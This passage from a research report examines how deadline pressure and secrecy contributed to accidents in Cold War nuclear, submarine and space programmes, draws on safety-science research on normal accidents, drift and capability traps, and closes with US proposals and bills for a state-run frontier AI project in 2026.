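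Later that year the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme for every part of a submarine that is exposed to sea pressure or needed to recover from flooding. The yard must be able to trace each part from the factory to its place in the ship and show that the work on it was correct. These requirements make it much harder to hand over a submarine with a promise to finish it later. The Navy also replaced brazing with welding on small pipes, X-rayed the joints, and redesigned the ballast system to empty the tanks seven times faster.

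*Thresher* entered service 13 months after its launch. *Greenling*, a sister ship under construction when *Thresher* sank, took 43 months and was 13 feet longer. Redesign probably accounts for most of the extra time, so the Navy was willing to wait much longer for a ship in the middle of the Cold War.

From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the more than 60 years since, it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* had no certificate from SUBSAFE, the programme the Navy created after the loss of *Thresher*. Two years before the sinking, the Navy needed ships at sea, so it cut back *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner and put off much of the SUBSAFE work. Nobody knows why *Scorpion* sank, so it is impossible to say whether that work would have saved it.

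### Comparing the two navies

In the years when the race was most intense, the American nuclear submarine fleet had more deaths than the Soviet fleet. By the end of 1968 it had lost 228 men in two sinkings, while the Soviet accidents that Ølgaard considers credible had killed fewer than 100, even on the highest counts.

The American advantage was in reactors. Ølgaard knows of no Western naval reactor that lost its coolant in the way K-19's did. In 1973 the American submarine *Guardfish* had a leak in its reactor cooling system, but the crew surfaced and stopped the leak without outside help. SUBSAFE does not explain this advantage, because it covers only flooding. A separate organisation under Admiral Hyman Rickover controlled the Navy's reactors. But the US Army had a serious reactor accident in Idaho in 1961, when a small reactor went critical during a shutdown and killed three men.

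The United States also had more money and a head start, so it could better tolerate a long delay to one ship. The comparison therefore shows that a navy in a race can enforce a slow, expensive inspection system, but not that the Soviet navy could have done so at the same cost.

Records are missing on both sides. Ølgaard warns that Western accidents may be under-reported, since by the 1990s more information was available about Soviet ones. The US Navy released most of its *Thresher* inquiry from 2020 onward, and only after a retired submarine captain sued. In 2003, more than 40 years after Zateyev's men died, the environmental group Bellona (2003) was still asking the Russian defence ministry to declassify the accidents on K-19 and 14 other submarines.

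Soviet investigations could also consider only the crew's part in an accident. In 1983 the submarine K-429 sank in shallow water during a test because its ventilation openings were open and nobody had checked its weight. A court sentenced the commander, Nikolay Suvorov, to ten years in prison. He told Bellona (2000) that he was not fully innocent, but that he had warned the judges that "more people will die" unless they told the truth about the accident.

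## What secrecy kept from workers, neighbours and other engineers

Suvorov was telling the judges that hiding the causes of one accident makes the next more likely, because other crews and engineers cannot learn from it. Secrecy can also do harm before any accident, because workers cannot avoid a hazard they do not know about, and neighbours cannot protect themselves from it or object to it.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

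The Manhattan Project relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information that managers thought the task required. At Los Alamos the colour of a badge showed how much its owner could know. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, scientists with white badges could learn whatever secrets their work required and attend a weekly colloquium. Guards with yellow badges could enter the laboratories, but nobody was to tell them anything secret.

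Patrick Cleary, a guard, was in the room when Slotin's screwdriver slipped. Wellerstein quotes his statement that he "did not actually know what the material or sphere was". Cleary fled, and the scientists called him back so they could work out where everyone had been standing. Knowing more might not have protected him, though, since the physicists in the room knew what the core was and had stayed to watch.

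Workers at Oak Ridge knew much less about the project than the Los Alamos scientists did. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, worked with uranium, which staff had to call "Tuballoy" under threat of prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

The best evidence that this secrecy was dangerous comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*. He recalls that Oak Ridge's staff kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but he went.

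Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched. They said they would. The Army's officers had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. They knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, as Feynman remembered it, and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water greatly reduces the amount needed. Uranium-235 dissolved in water can go critical with about 0.8 kilograms.

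Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much would be safe. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to move the boxes further apart.

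The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining why. Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the reasons. Oppenheimer had told him to say the part about responsibility if he needed to. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

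After Feynman's explanation, the staff set up groups to make their own calculations. The engineers designed the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When they showed Feynman the plans a few months later, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. They traced the pipes and found a real fault.

Feynman told this story decades later, as a comedy with himself as the hero, so some details may be too neat. But the 1953 accident at Mayak supports his point about rules. Operators there with no training in criticality filled vessels that were required to stay empty.

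Secrecy could also slow the work. At Los Alamos, young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, they worked nights without supervision, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Part of the gain came from replacing a distracted supervisor and from running several problems through the machines at once, but the explanation also helped the schedule.

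### The neighbours

After the 1957 explosion, people in the Urals could see the precautions but not learn the reason for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes reports from CIA informants, one of whom described inspectors checking food at the entrance to Chelyabinsk's market. In 1960, while helping with a harvest, he saw signs forbidding people to drink from the Techa River.

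Another informant said that every shop selling milk or meat had closed in Kamensk-Uralsky, a city about 100 kilometres north-east of Mayak, and that new supplies arrived two days later. A few prominent citizens angered others by wearing radiation counters that nobody else could get. These accounts are partly hearsay, but they suggest that officials were protecting people from a danger they would not name. Without knowing the danger, families could not judge whether their own cows or vegetables were safe.

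Hanford's managers did not warn people downwind before the Green Run. The British government, by contrast, banned local milk within days of the Windscale fire, even though it later withheld the full report on the causes. It could warn people downwind without revealing anything about its weapons.

British openness had limits. Lord Hatch, citing Macmillan's papers, claimed in Parliament that an earlier release from Windscale in 1957 had contaminated more than 800 farms and that the public had not been told (Hansard, 1989).

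Secrecy also made the harm harder to prove. British scientists could measure the iodine in local people's thyroids soon after the Windscale fire. Hanford's iodine had decayed decades before the plant's neighbours learned of the releases, so the thyroid study there had to rely on people's memories of what had been eaten at the time.

### How long accidents stayed hidden

| Accident | When the public learned | Delay | Who hid what | Reason |
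|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin, May 1946 | Within days, from a Los Alamos press release | 4 days | Los Alamos hid little | None needed |
| Hanford's iodine, 1944–47, and the Green Run, 1949 | 1986 | 37 to 42 years | The Manhattan Project, then the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force, hid the releases | Plutonium production and ways of detecting Soviet plants were military secrets |
| Mayak tank, September 1957 | 1976, from Zhores Medvedev; 1989, officially | 19 and 32 years | The Soviet government hid the explosion | The plant was military |
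| Windscale, October 1957 | The fire within days; the full Penney report in January 1988 | 30 years for the report | Macmillan withheld the report | To protect nuclear cooperation with the United States |
| R-16 missile, October 1960 | 1976, briefly, from Medvedev; 1989, in the Soviet press | 16 and 28 years | The Soviet government said Nedelin had died in a plane crash | Probably to hide the state of its missile programme |
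| Bondarenko, March 1961 | 1986, in the Soviet press | 25 years | The Soviet government hid his death | Probably to protect the space programme's reputation |
| K-19, July 1961 | Around 1990 | Nearly 30 years | The navy hid the accident, and doctors recorded radiation sickness as a nervous disorder | The submarines were military secrets |

Los Alamos was unusually open about Slotin. Doctors also described his injuries, along with those of Daghlian and Graves, in a medical journal in 1952, without naming the men. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times quoted Tass giving the Soviet government's explanation for hiding the Mayak explosion.

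### The CIA and Kyshtym

The Mayak explosion is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town. The CIA first heard of it on 23 May 1958, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a 1977 press report. Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion that most people believed had killed scores of people. Later informants gave different dates and places, and one of them could not say whether the explosion had been nuclear or chemical.

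The CIA published none of this. In November 1976 Medvedev described the accident in *New Scientist*, and a nuclear safety campaign group then asked for the agency's files. In 1977 the CIA released 14 documents, three of which were press items, and withheld 15. In its letter, the agency mainly cited laws protecting classified material and intelligence sources.

Rabl (2012) argues in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the disaster by 1960, but that the agency kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and prevent questions about the safety of Hanford.

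The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) supports only part of this. Advisers had suggested publishing an account to correct exaggerated stories. The memo recommends against it, partly because the agency could "get caught in the middle" of the American debate over nuclear power and waste. But it also calls an explosion in stored waste "a scientifically incredible event", so the writer either lacked a clear picture of the accident or did not believe it. The memo is also weak evidence of the CIA's motives in the first 18 years, when it would routinely have kept informants' reports secret.

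Secrecy about the Mayak explosion affected American engineers. Congressman Morris Udall asked the Department of Energy what the accident meant for the country's nuclear waste. In January 1978 the department replied that it had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste. Some of Hanford's tanks already held the ferrocyanide waste that caused serious concern around 1990, soon after the Soviet government admitted the Mayak explosion. Hanford's chemists could have recognised that hazard without Soviet news, but the department would have found it very hard to give Udall that answer if the explosion had been confirmed.

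Scientists at Oak Ridge learned more about the Soviet nuclear accident by reading Soviet ecology journals. *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) is a transcript of Stanley Auerbach explaining their work to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found at least 115 articles on how radioactive substances moved through lakes, plants and animals. One study involved 21 contaminated deer, which would have needed a large range, and some of the lakes covered up to about 20 square kilometres. Researchers were unlikely to have contaminated so much land on purpose.

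Auerbach's team concluded that there had been an accident but doubted part of Medvedev's explanation. The lakes and soil held over 100 times as much strontium-90 as caesium-137, a ratio that did not match ordinary stored waste. One commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had also seen classified intelligence, and he answered that this was a very difficult question for him.

In 1982 a Los Alamos report, *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, still blamed the contamination on general Soviet carelessness and rejected the idea of a waste accident. Soviet records opened after 1991 showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than his American critics, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019).

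### Macmillan and the Penney report

When Penney finished his report on the Windscale fire in late October 1957, Macmillan had just been in Washington. President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to restore nuclear cooperation with Britain, and the launch of Sputnik that month had made the Americans more willing. Barnaby reports that Macmillan feared the fire would help the Americans who still opposed cooperation. According to Sun, an engineer at Sellafield (formerly Windscale), Macmillan wrote that publication might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". He then recalled every copy of the report.

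He may also have wanted to protect public confidence in the nuclear industry. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a news broadcast, states that he ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage that confidence.

On 8 November Macmillan told the House of Commons that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information", and he published a less technical version of the accident report that Penney's committee had prepared. Hansard (1957) records that one member asked whether an unusual experiment had been under way. Macmillan replied that the accident had happened during "a routine maintenance operation" and that nobody had been doing a special experiment for civil or military purposes. His answer was true of the annealing, but he did not mention that the pile held flammable cartridges for making hydrogen-bomb material.

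The same member wanted an independent committee to investigate such accidents. Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another.

Secrecy hurt the staff at Windscale most. In December 1957 their union complained that the published account blamed the decisive error on a scientist who had not been there when colleagues made the decision, according to the Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957). The union also said that nobody had yet found the main cause of the accident.

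Secrecy kept less from other engineers than from workers and neighbours. The government published a technical committee's final report on 3 July 1958, the day Britain and the United States signed their new nuclear agreement (Hansard 1958). The committee wanted better instruments in Pile 2 before anyone annealed it again. When the Penney papers became public in 1988, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, said they contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects and that the government had published four White Papers within a year (Hansard 1988). Parkinson had an interest in defending the nuclear industry, but the 1958 report supports him on the engineering.

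### What secrecy protected

Some secrecy had a real military purpose. Germany could have used American results during the war, and the Soviet Union did use them afterwards. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and spy, supplied many of them. Keeping Oak Ridge's workers ignorant did not stop him, because he had wide access to secrets, but it may have limited what other spies could take.

The amount of iodine in the air around Hanford could have helped Soviet analysts estimate the plant's plutonium output, just as the Air Force hoped to estimate the output of Soviet plants. Officials could have advised neighbours to stay indoors during the Green Run without releasing any figures, but the advice would have drawn attention to the test.

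Organisations working in secret also passed on lessons. American scientists warned the British about energy stored in graphite, and the two countries agreed a plutonium limit with Canada in 1949, while Britain was still shut out of American weapons work. The US Navy created its SUBSAFE safety programme within months of losing the submarine *Thresher*. It kept most of the inquiry secret for more than half a century, but the engineers who needed the findings had them.

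Open programmes had accidents too. The Apollo 1 fire became public immediately, but two Air Force technicians died in an oxygen chamber four days later.

### Did secrecy cause repeat accidents?

There is no clear evidence that secrecy caused any of the repeated accidents in these programmes. That would require evidence that the people in the second accident did not know about the first, and that they would have acted differently if they had known.

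The closest case is a pair of refuelling accidents in the Soviet navy. Workers on the submarine K-431 repeated a mistake made on K-11 twenty years earlier. Some engineers had probably learned from the first accident, since newer submarines had a safer design, but there is no evidence on whether the workers on K-431 had heard of it.

In 1958 Los Alamos accepted a wait for narrower vessels because its written limits on plutonium had worked so far. If it had known that written limits at the Soviet plant Mayak had failed to prevent criticality accidents in 1953 and 1957, it might have installed the vessels before its own operator died in one that December.

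However, knowing about a danger was not always enough to make people work more safely. Slotin's group knew how Daghlian had died, but nine months later they were still assembling the same core by hand.

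## How far haste explains the accidents

People may ignore a known danger because they are in a hurry, but also because of habit, bad design or overconfidence. Four questions help to tell these causes apart. Did the project have a dated deadline or an output quota? Did anyone know about the missing precaution? Did managers skip it to meet the deadline? Did safety practices improve when the pressure eased?

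| Accident | Deadline or quota? | Known precaution? | Skipped to meet the date? | Better when pressure eased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine, 1944–47 | Yes, until August 1945 | Yes, longer cooling | Yes, during the war | Yes, from January 1946 |
| Daghlian and Slotin, 1945–46 | No | Yes, remote control | Only in the wartime choice of hand methods | No, only after the second death |
| Mayak fuel recovery, 1949 | Yes, the first bomb | Yes, unloading into water | Yes | Unknown |
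| Mayak plutonium vessel, 1953 | Probably a quota | Yes, limits on each vessel | Probably, to make room | Pressure continued |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes, a spring test series | Yes, evacuation | No | Pressure continued |
| Mayak waste tank, 1957 | Probably a quota | Yes, working cooling | No record of it | Pressure continued |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | Yes, an expected test ban | Partly | Yes for the cartridges, no for the second heating | Unknown, as the piles never ran again |
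| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Yes, 7 November | Yes, draining the missile and clearing the pad | Yes | Pressure continued |
| K-19 reactor, 1961 | Yes, the state plan | Yes, emergency cooling | Yes, by some accounts | Later ships were safer, for several reasons |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Yes, the end of the decade | Yes, fewer flammable materials | Partly | NASA changed the cabin with the deadline still in force |
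| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Yes, spring 1967 | Yes, another uncrewed flight | Probably | Pressure continued |
| K-27 reactor, 1968 | Yes, a naval exercise | Yes, cleaning the coolant | Yes | Unknown |

Haste explains four of the twelve accidents well: the Mayak fuel recovery, the R-16, K-27 and Hanford's wartime iodine releases. At Hanford, it explains only the iodine that escaped before the end of August 1945, about 40 per cent of the total. It explains little about Castle Bravo or the two deaths at Los Alamos.

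One way to judge the doubtful cases is to imagine each project with three more months. Soyuz would have had time for another uncrewed flight. K-19's pipe would probably still have cracked, but the yard might have had time to install a working emergency cooling system. Apollo 1 would probably still have burned, because NASA did not consider the test hazardous and its engineers would probably have spent the extra time on unfinished changes to the spacecraft.

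Three more months would not have helped prevent the Windscale fire, because Britain could have made its tritium outside Pile 1 only by dropping the test-ban deadline altogether.

It is hard to tell whether practice improved when the pressure eased. Most of the programmes changed their methods because people had died, while the race was still on. Hanford is the only one where a precaution clearly returned before an accident forced the change.

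### Accidents that would have happened anyway

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and said they happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that a fault spreads before anyone can understand it. Adding backup equipment may not help, because it makes the system more complex. If Perrow is right, unhurried projects should have such accidents about as often as hurried ones.

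The R-16 explosion looks like what Perrow called a normal accident, since a sequencer, a set of batteries and some broken membranes combined in a way the commission had overlooked. But the crew's haste helped cause that combination. A deadline can make a system more tightly coupled by removing the pauses in which someone might notice a mistake. Perrow's theory fits the Mayak accidents badly, because the waste tank took weeks to dry out and the vessel that went critical in 1953 was a simple steel container.

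*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's categories of complexity and coupling do not predict which industries are dangerous. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues think the risk depends on how each system is designed. Air traffic control is safe partly because it is designed to keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

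Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They attributed the safety of these "high-reliability organisations" to expert staff, stable technical processes, a high priority for safety and close attention to small problems. A project with these qualities should be able to hurry without having more accidents, and the US Navy's record since SUBSAFE partly supports this.

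However, the researchers studied the carriers in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues point out that a carrier then has a safety margin because it has many ways to delay or divert an aircraft. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a wartime project that cannot wait. High-reliability researchers also value workers who get around foolish rules in a crisis, but the operators at Mayak in 1953 got around a sensible rule because nobody had told them what it was for.

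The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He did not think the optimists had "a naive belief" in perfectly rational people, according to a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019). But the formerly classified archives he searched contained what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls frightening "close calls". Leveson and colleagues note that a near miss can be evidence for either theory, since either the protections or luck may have kept the weapon from going off.

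### Drifting towards an accident

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights and had come to treat it as acceptable. Her account predicts that accidents will follow a run of successes, and that the people involved will not feel they are taking a new risk. Extra time would not help them, because they see nothing to use it for. This explanation fits Apollo 1 and the hand-run experiments at Los Alamos better than deadline pressure does. It also fits Windscale, where signs of a burst cartridge did not alarm the staff because they had seen others burst.

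Cost and schedule can still lead people to accept the first departure from the rules. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. In one of their examples, Boeing, under business pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner used the subsystem differently, and the fatal crashes that followed led to the whole fleet being grounded for more than a year.

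In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process. In his model, people work within three limits. Beyond one the organisation loses too much money, beyond another the work becomes too hard, and beyond the third it becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit, which is usually the hardest of the three to see. Day-to-day variation then carries someone across it.

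Backup protections can hide this drift. If a plant has several, losing one has no visible effect, so nobody hurries to repair it. Rasmussen's example is the British ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbour had each made decisions that reduced the safety margin, and none of them could see the combined effect. He thought that without the final mistake, another would have caused the accident later.

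The Mayak waste tank fits this model well. Its instruments failed, its pipe seals broke and its cooling became part-time, and the plant kept operating after each change. This could have happened without any single order to skip a precaution. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift under pressure for better performance. The simulation shows that the mechanism is consistent but not that it caused any particular accident.

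### Taking time from maintenance

Managers may also get evidence that neglecting maintenance is working. When staff move hours from maintenance to production, output rises immediately because equipment takes time to wear out. Breakdowns then reduce output, managers demand more work, and staff cut maintenance again. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this cycle the capability trap.

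Suppose a plant has 100 hours of labour a week and spends 80 on production and 20 on maintenance. In perfect condition, it makes one unit per hour of production. Each week it loses 5 per cent of its current condition to wear, and each hour of maintenance restores a quarter of a percentage point, so 20 hours are just enough to keep it at 100 per cent. A manager who needs more output then moves 10 hours from maintenance to production.

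| Week | Condition of the plant | Units made | Units without the change | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| 5 | 91% | 82 | 80 | +29 |
| 12 | 78% | 71 | 80 | −6 |
| 26 | 64% | 57 | 80 | −247 |

Cutting the 20 hours of maintenance raises total output by about 7 per cent if the deadline is five weeks away. After six months, the plant has lost about three weeks of normal production. If the manager restores the hours at that point, output first falls from 57 units to 51, so a manager who looks only at the next week's output will never restore them. Output takes four weeks to overtake what the plant would have made without the repair effort.

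In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers want each person to do six more hours of productive work a week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see all six hours and conclude that their staff had been lazy, so they apply more pressure next time. Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each concealed faults in the hope that a colleague's would come out first.

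Repenning and Sterman built the theory partly on a study of an American carmaker. Their 2002 paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, describes interviews with 56 people there about one improvement programme that succeeded and one that failed.

Their best figures come from DuPont, the company that had built Hanford. In 1991 DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the best chemical companies, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Plants that adopted more planned maintenance by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 per cent, though the early adopters may also have had better managers. At a BP refinery in Ohio that tried the same approach, maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months.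 Yearly pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 to 131, and safety incidents fell by three quarters.

If hurried work wears down a plant in this way, it may cause an accident long after the deadline, so an accident in a calm year does not rule out haste as a cause. Mayak's tank, for example, exploded eight years after the first Soviet bomb test. But the same reasoning could be used to blame haste for almost any accident without evidence, so it should be backed by a record of when and why upkeep lapsed. Mayak's record does not show when or why the plant first let the tank's instruments fail.

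### Hurried successes and calm failures

The table of twelve accidents leaves out hurried projects that went well and unhurried ones that failed, so it cannot show how often haste leads to disaster.

Enrico Fermi's first reactor was a hurried project that went well. The physicists had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there, so they built it under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Working in shifts, they stacked the graphite and uranium in about two weeks. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step, he waited for the neutron count to settle and compared it with his prediction. When an automatic safety rod dropped because its trigger was set too low, he stopped the work for lunch. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod,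 and three others waited above the reactor with a cadmium solution to pour over it. That afternoon the reactor ran for a few minutes at half a watt.

In its haste, the project gave up one important precaution, distance from the city. It kept the others, most of which took only minutes. The successful result does not prove that the site was a wise choice, but it does show that people in a race can refuse to rush the dangerous step. DuPont did something similar when it built Hanford's reactors with room for extra fuel.

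The first American Polaris submarine, *George Washington*, is a closer match for K-19. After Sputnik, the Navy brought its delivery forward by years. Builders saved time by cutting apart an attack submarine they had already started and adding a missile section. *George Washington* left on its first patrol on 15 November 1960, three days after the Soviet navy accepted K-19, and served for more than 20 years without a reactor accident like K-19's.

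SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, had a fatal accident although the project was not rushed. It was a prototype for supplying power to remote bases. Operators had shut it down for maintenance before Christmas 1960, and on the night of 3 January 1961 three men were reconnecting the machinery that moved the control rods. The job required lifting the central rod about 10 centimetres, but one of them raised it about half a metre, and the reactor became prompt critical. The water flashed into steam, and the explosion killed all three.

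The reactor was due to restart the next day, but there is no sign that the men were rushing, and the Army was not racing anyone to finish it. Nobody knows why the man pulled the rod so far. The rods had been sticking, and the design allowed one rod to start a chain reaction by itself, so a single mistake could cause the accident. A safer design was a known precaution, and no deadline explains why the reactor lacked one.

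Accidents also happened outside the arms race. Five of the 38 accidents with reactors and experiments that McLaughlin and colleagues list were in Canada, Yugoslavia, Belgium and Argentina, none of which was building nuclear weapons at the time.

### Mines, medicines and measured pressure

Researchers can avoid the bias of a list of disasters by studying a whole industry, including the workplaces where nothing went wrong. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) does this for American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World prices for metals such as gold and copper change for reasons outside any single American mine's control. When the price is high, an hour spent on safety instead of digging costs the mine more, so price is a good proxy for production pressure.

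A 1 per cent rise in the price of a mine's output led to 0.15 per cent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Government inspectors also found 0.13 per cent more violations of safety rules. Severe injuries rose too, so the increase was not just workers reporting more minor ones. Injuries also rose among experienced miners, so new recruits did not account for all of the increase. The effect is modest. If it held for large changes, a doubling of the price would raise the injury rate by about 11 per cent.

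High prices also bring in money that a mine could spend on safety. To separate this effect from that of haste, Charles and colleagues studied mines whose owners also mined a different metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the owner had more cash but no extra reason to hurry the first mine, and the first mine's injury rate fell. Apollo had both a large budget and a deadline, so its money may have offset some of the pressure.

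Some studies seem to contradict the link between production and injuries. *Profitability and occupational injuries in U.S. underground coal mines* (Asfaw, Mark and Pana-Cryan, 2012) used 5,669 yearly records from 1992 to 2008. Mines with 10 per cent more revenue per hour worked had 0.9 per cent fewer injuries overall and 1.6 per cent fewer of the most serious ones. Good managers might both raise revenue and prevent injuries, so the higher revenue may not be the cause. Earlier research on airlines also linked low profits with worse safety.

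High output does not always mean haste, since a mine with good equipment and easily mined coal can produce more per hour without hurrying anyone. *Safety vs. Productivity and Other Factors in US Underground Coal Mines* (2001) reports that in 1996 the more productive mines tended to have less severe injuries than others of similar size, though the pattern was unclear among small mines.

Drug approval is a closer comparison with a launch date, because the US Food and Drug Administration has deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster just before these deadlines, and that drugs approved then have more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. In an earlier study reported by the trade magazine MM+M, 14 per cent of 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had serious safety problems (about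 14 drugs), against 3 per cent of 216 others (six or seven). These numbers are small, and reviewers may also take longest over the drugs they doubt most, which would make late approvals riskier even without a deadline.

Drug approval dates give a cleaner test, since a drug's risks don't depend on the time of year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 20 per cent of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved during the surges had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. No law required reviewers to finish by those dates, so self-imposed deadlines may be enough to make people's work worse.

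Mines also have fewer accidents when people come to fear an accident more than lost output. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) compares coal mines before and after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11 per cent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower. The range is wide, but it suggests that the mines could have avoided many of the earlier accidents with a loss of productivity they could bear.

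## What the record implies for a state AI project

A state AI project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build the most advanced AI. The United States had not announced one by early December 2026, but the idea has official supporters, who often name the Manhattan Project as their model.

### Official plans by December 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a state AI project first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners approved the report, which called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill orders for them before others.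 Both steps would speed up the work, and neither concerns safety. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies.

There is no public sign that Congress has acted on the proposal, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The government's Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research, relies on private partners. An essay from CAFE, a legal commentary site, objects to the wartime language around the mission because the government owned the bomb, whereas nobody has settled who will profit from Genesis.

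In 2026 the Trump administration relied mainly on voluntary agreements. A June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) describes as voluntary. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

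The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

China's government also works through companies. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees argue that China deliberately spreads open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries depend on them. They say state policy and capital support this. If they are right, the state is directing the effort, but unlike in a secret wartime project, the companies are giving much of the product away.

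By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
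| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
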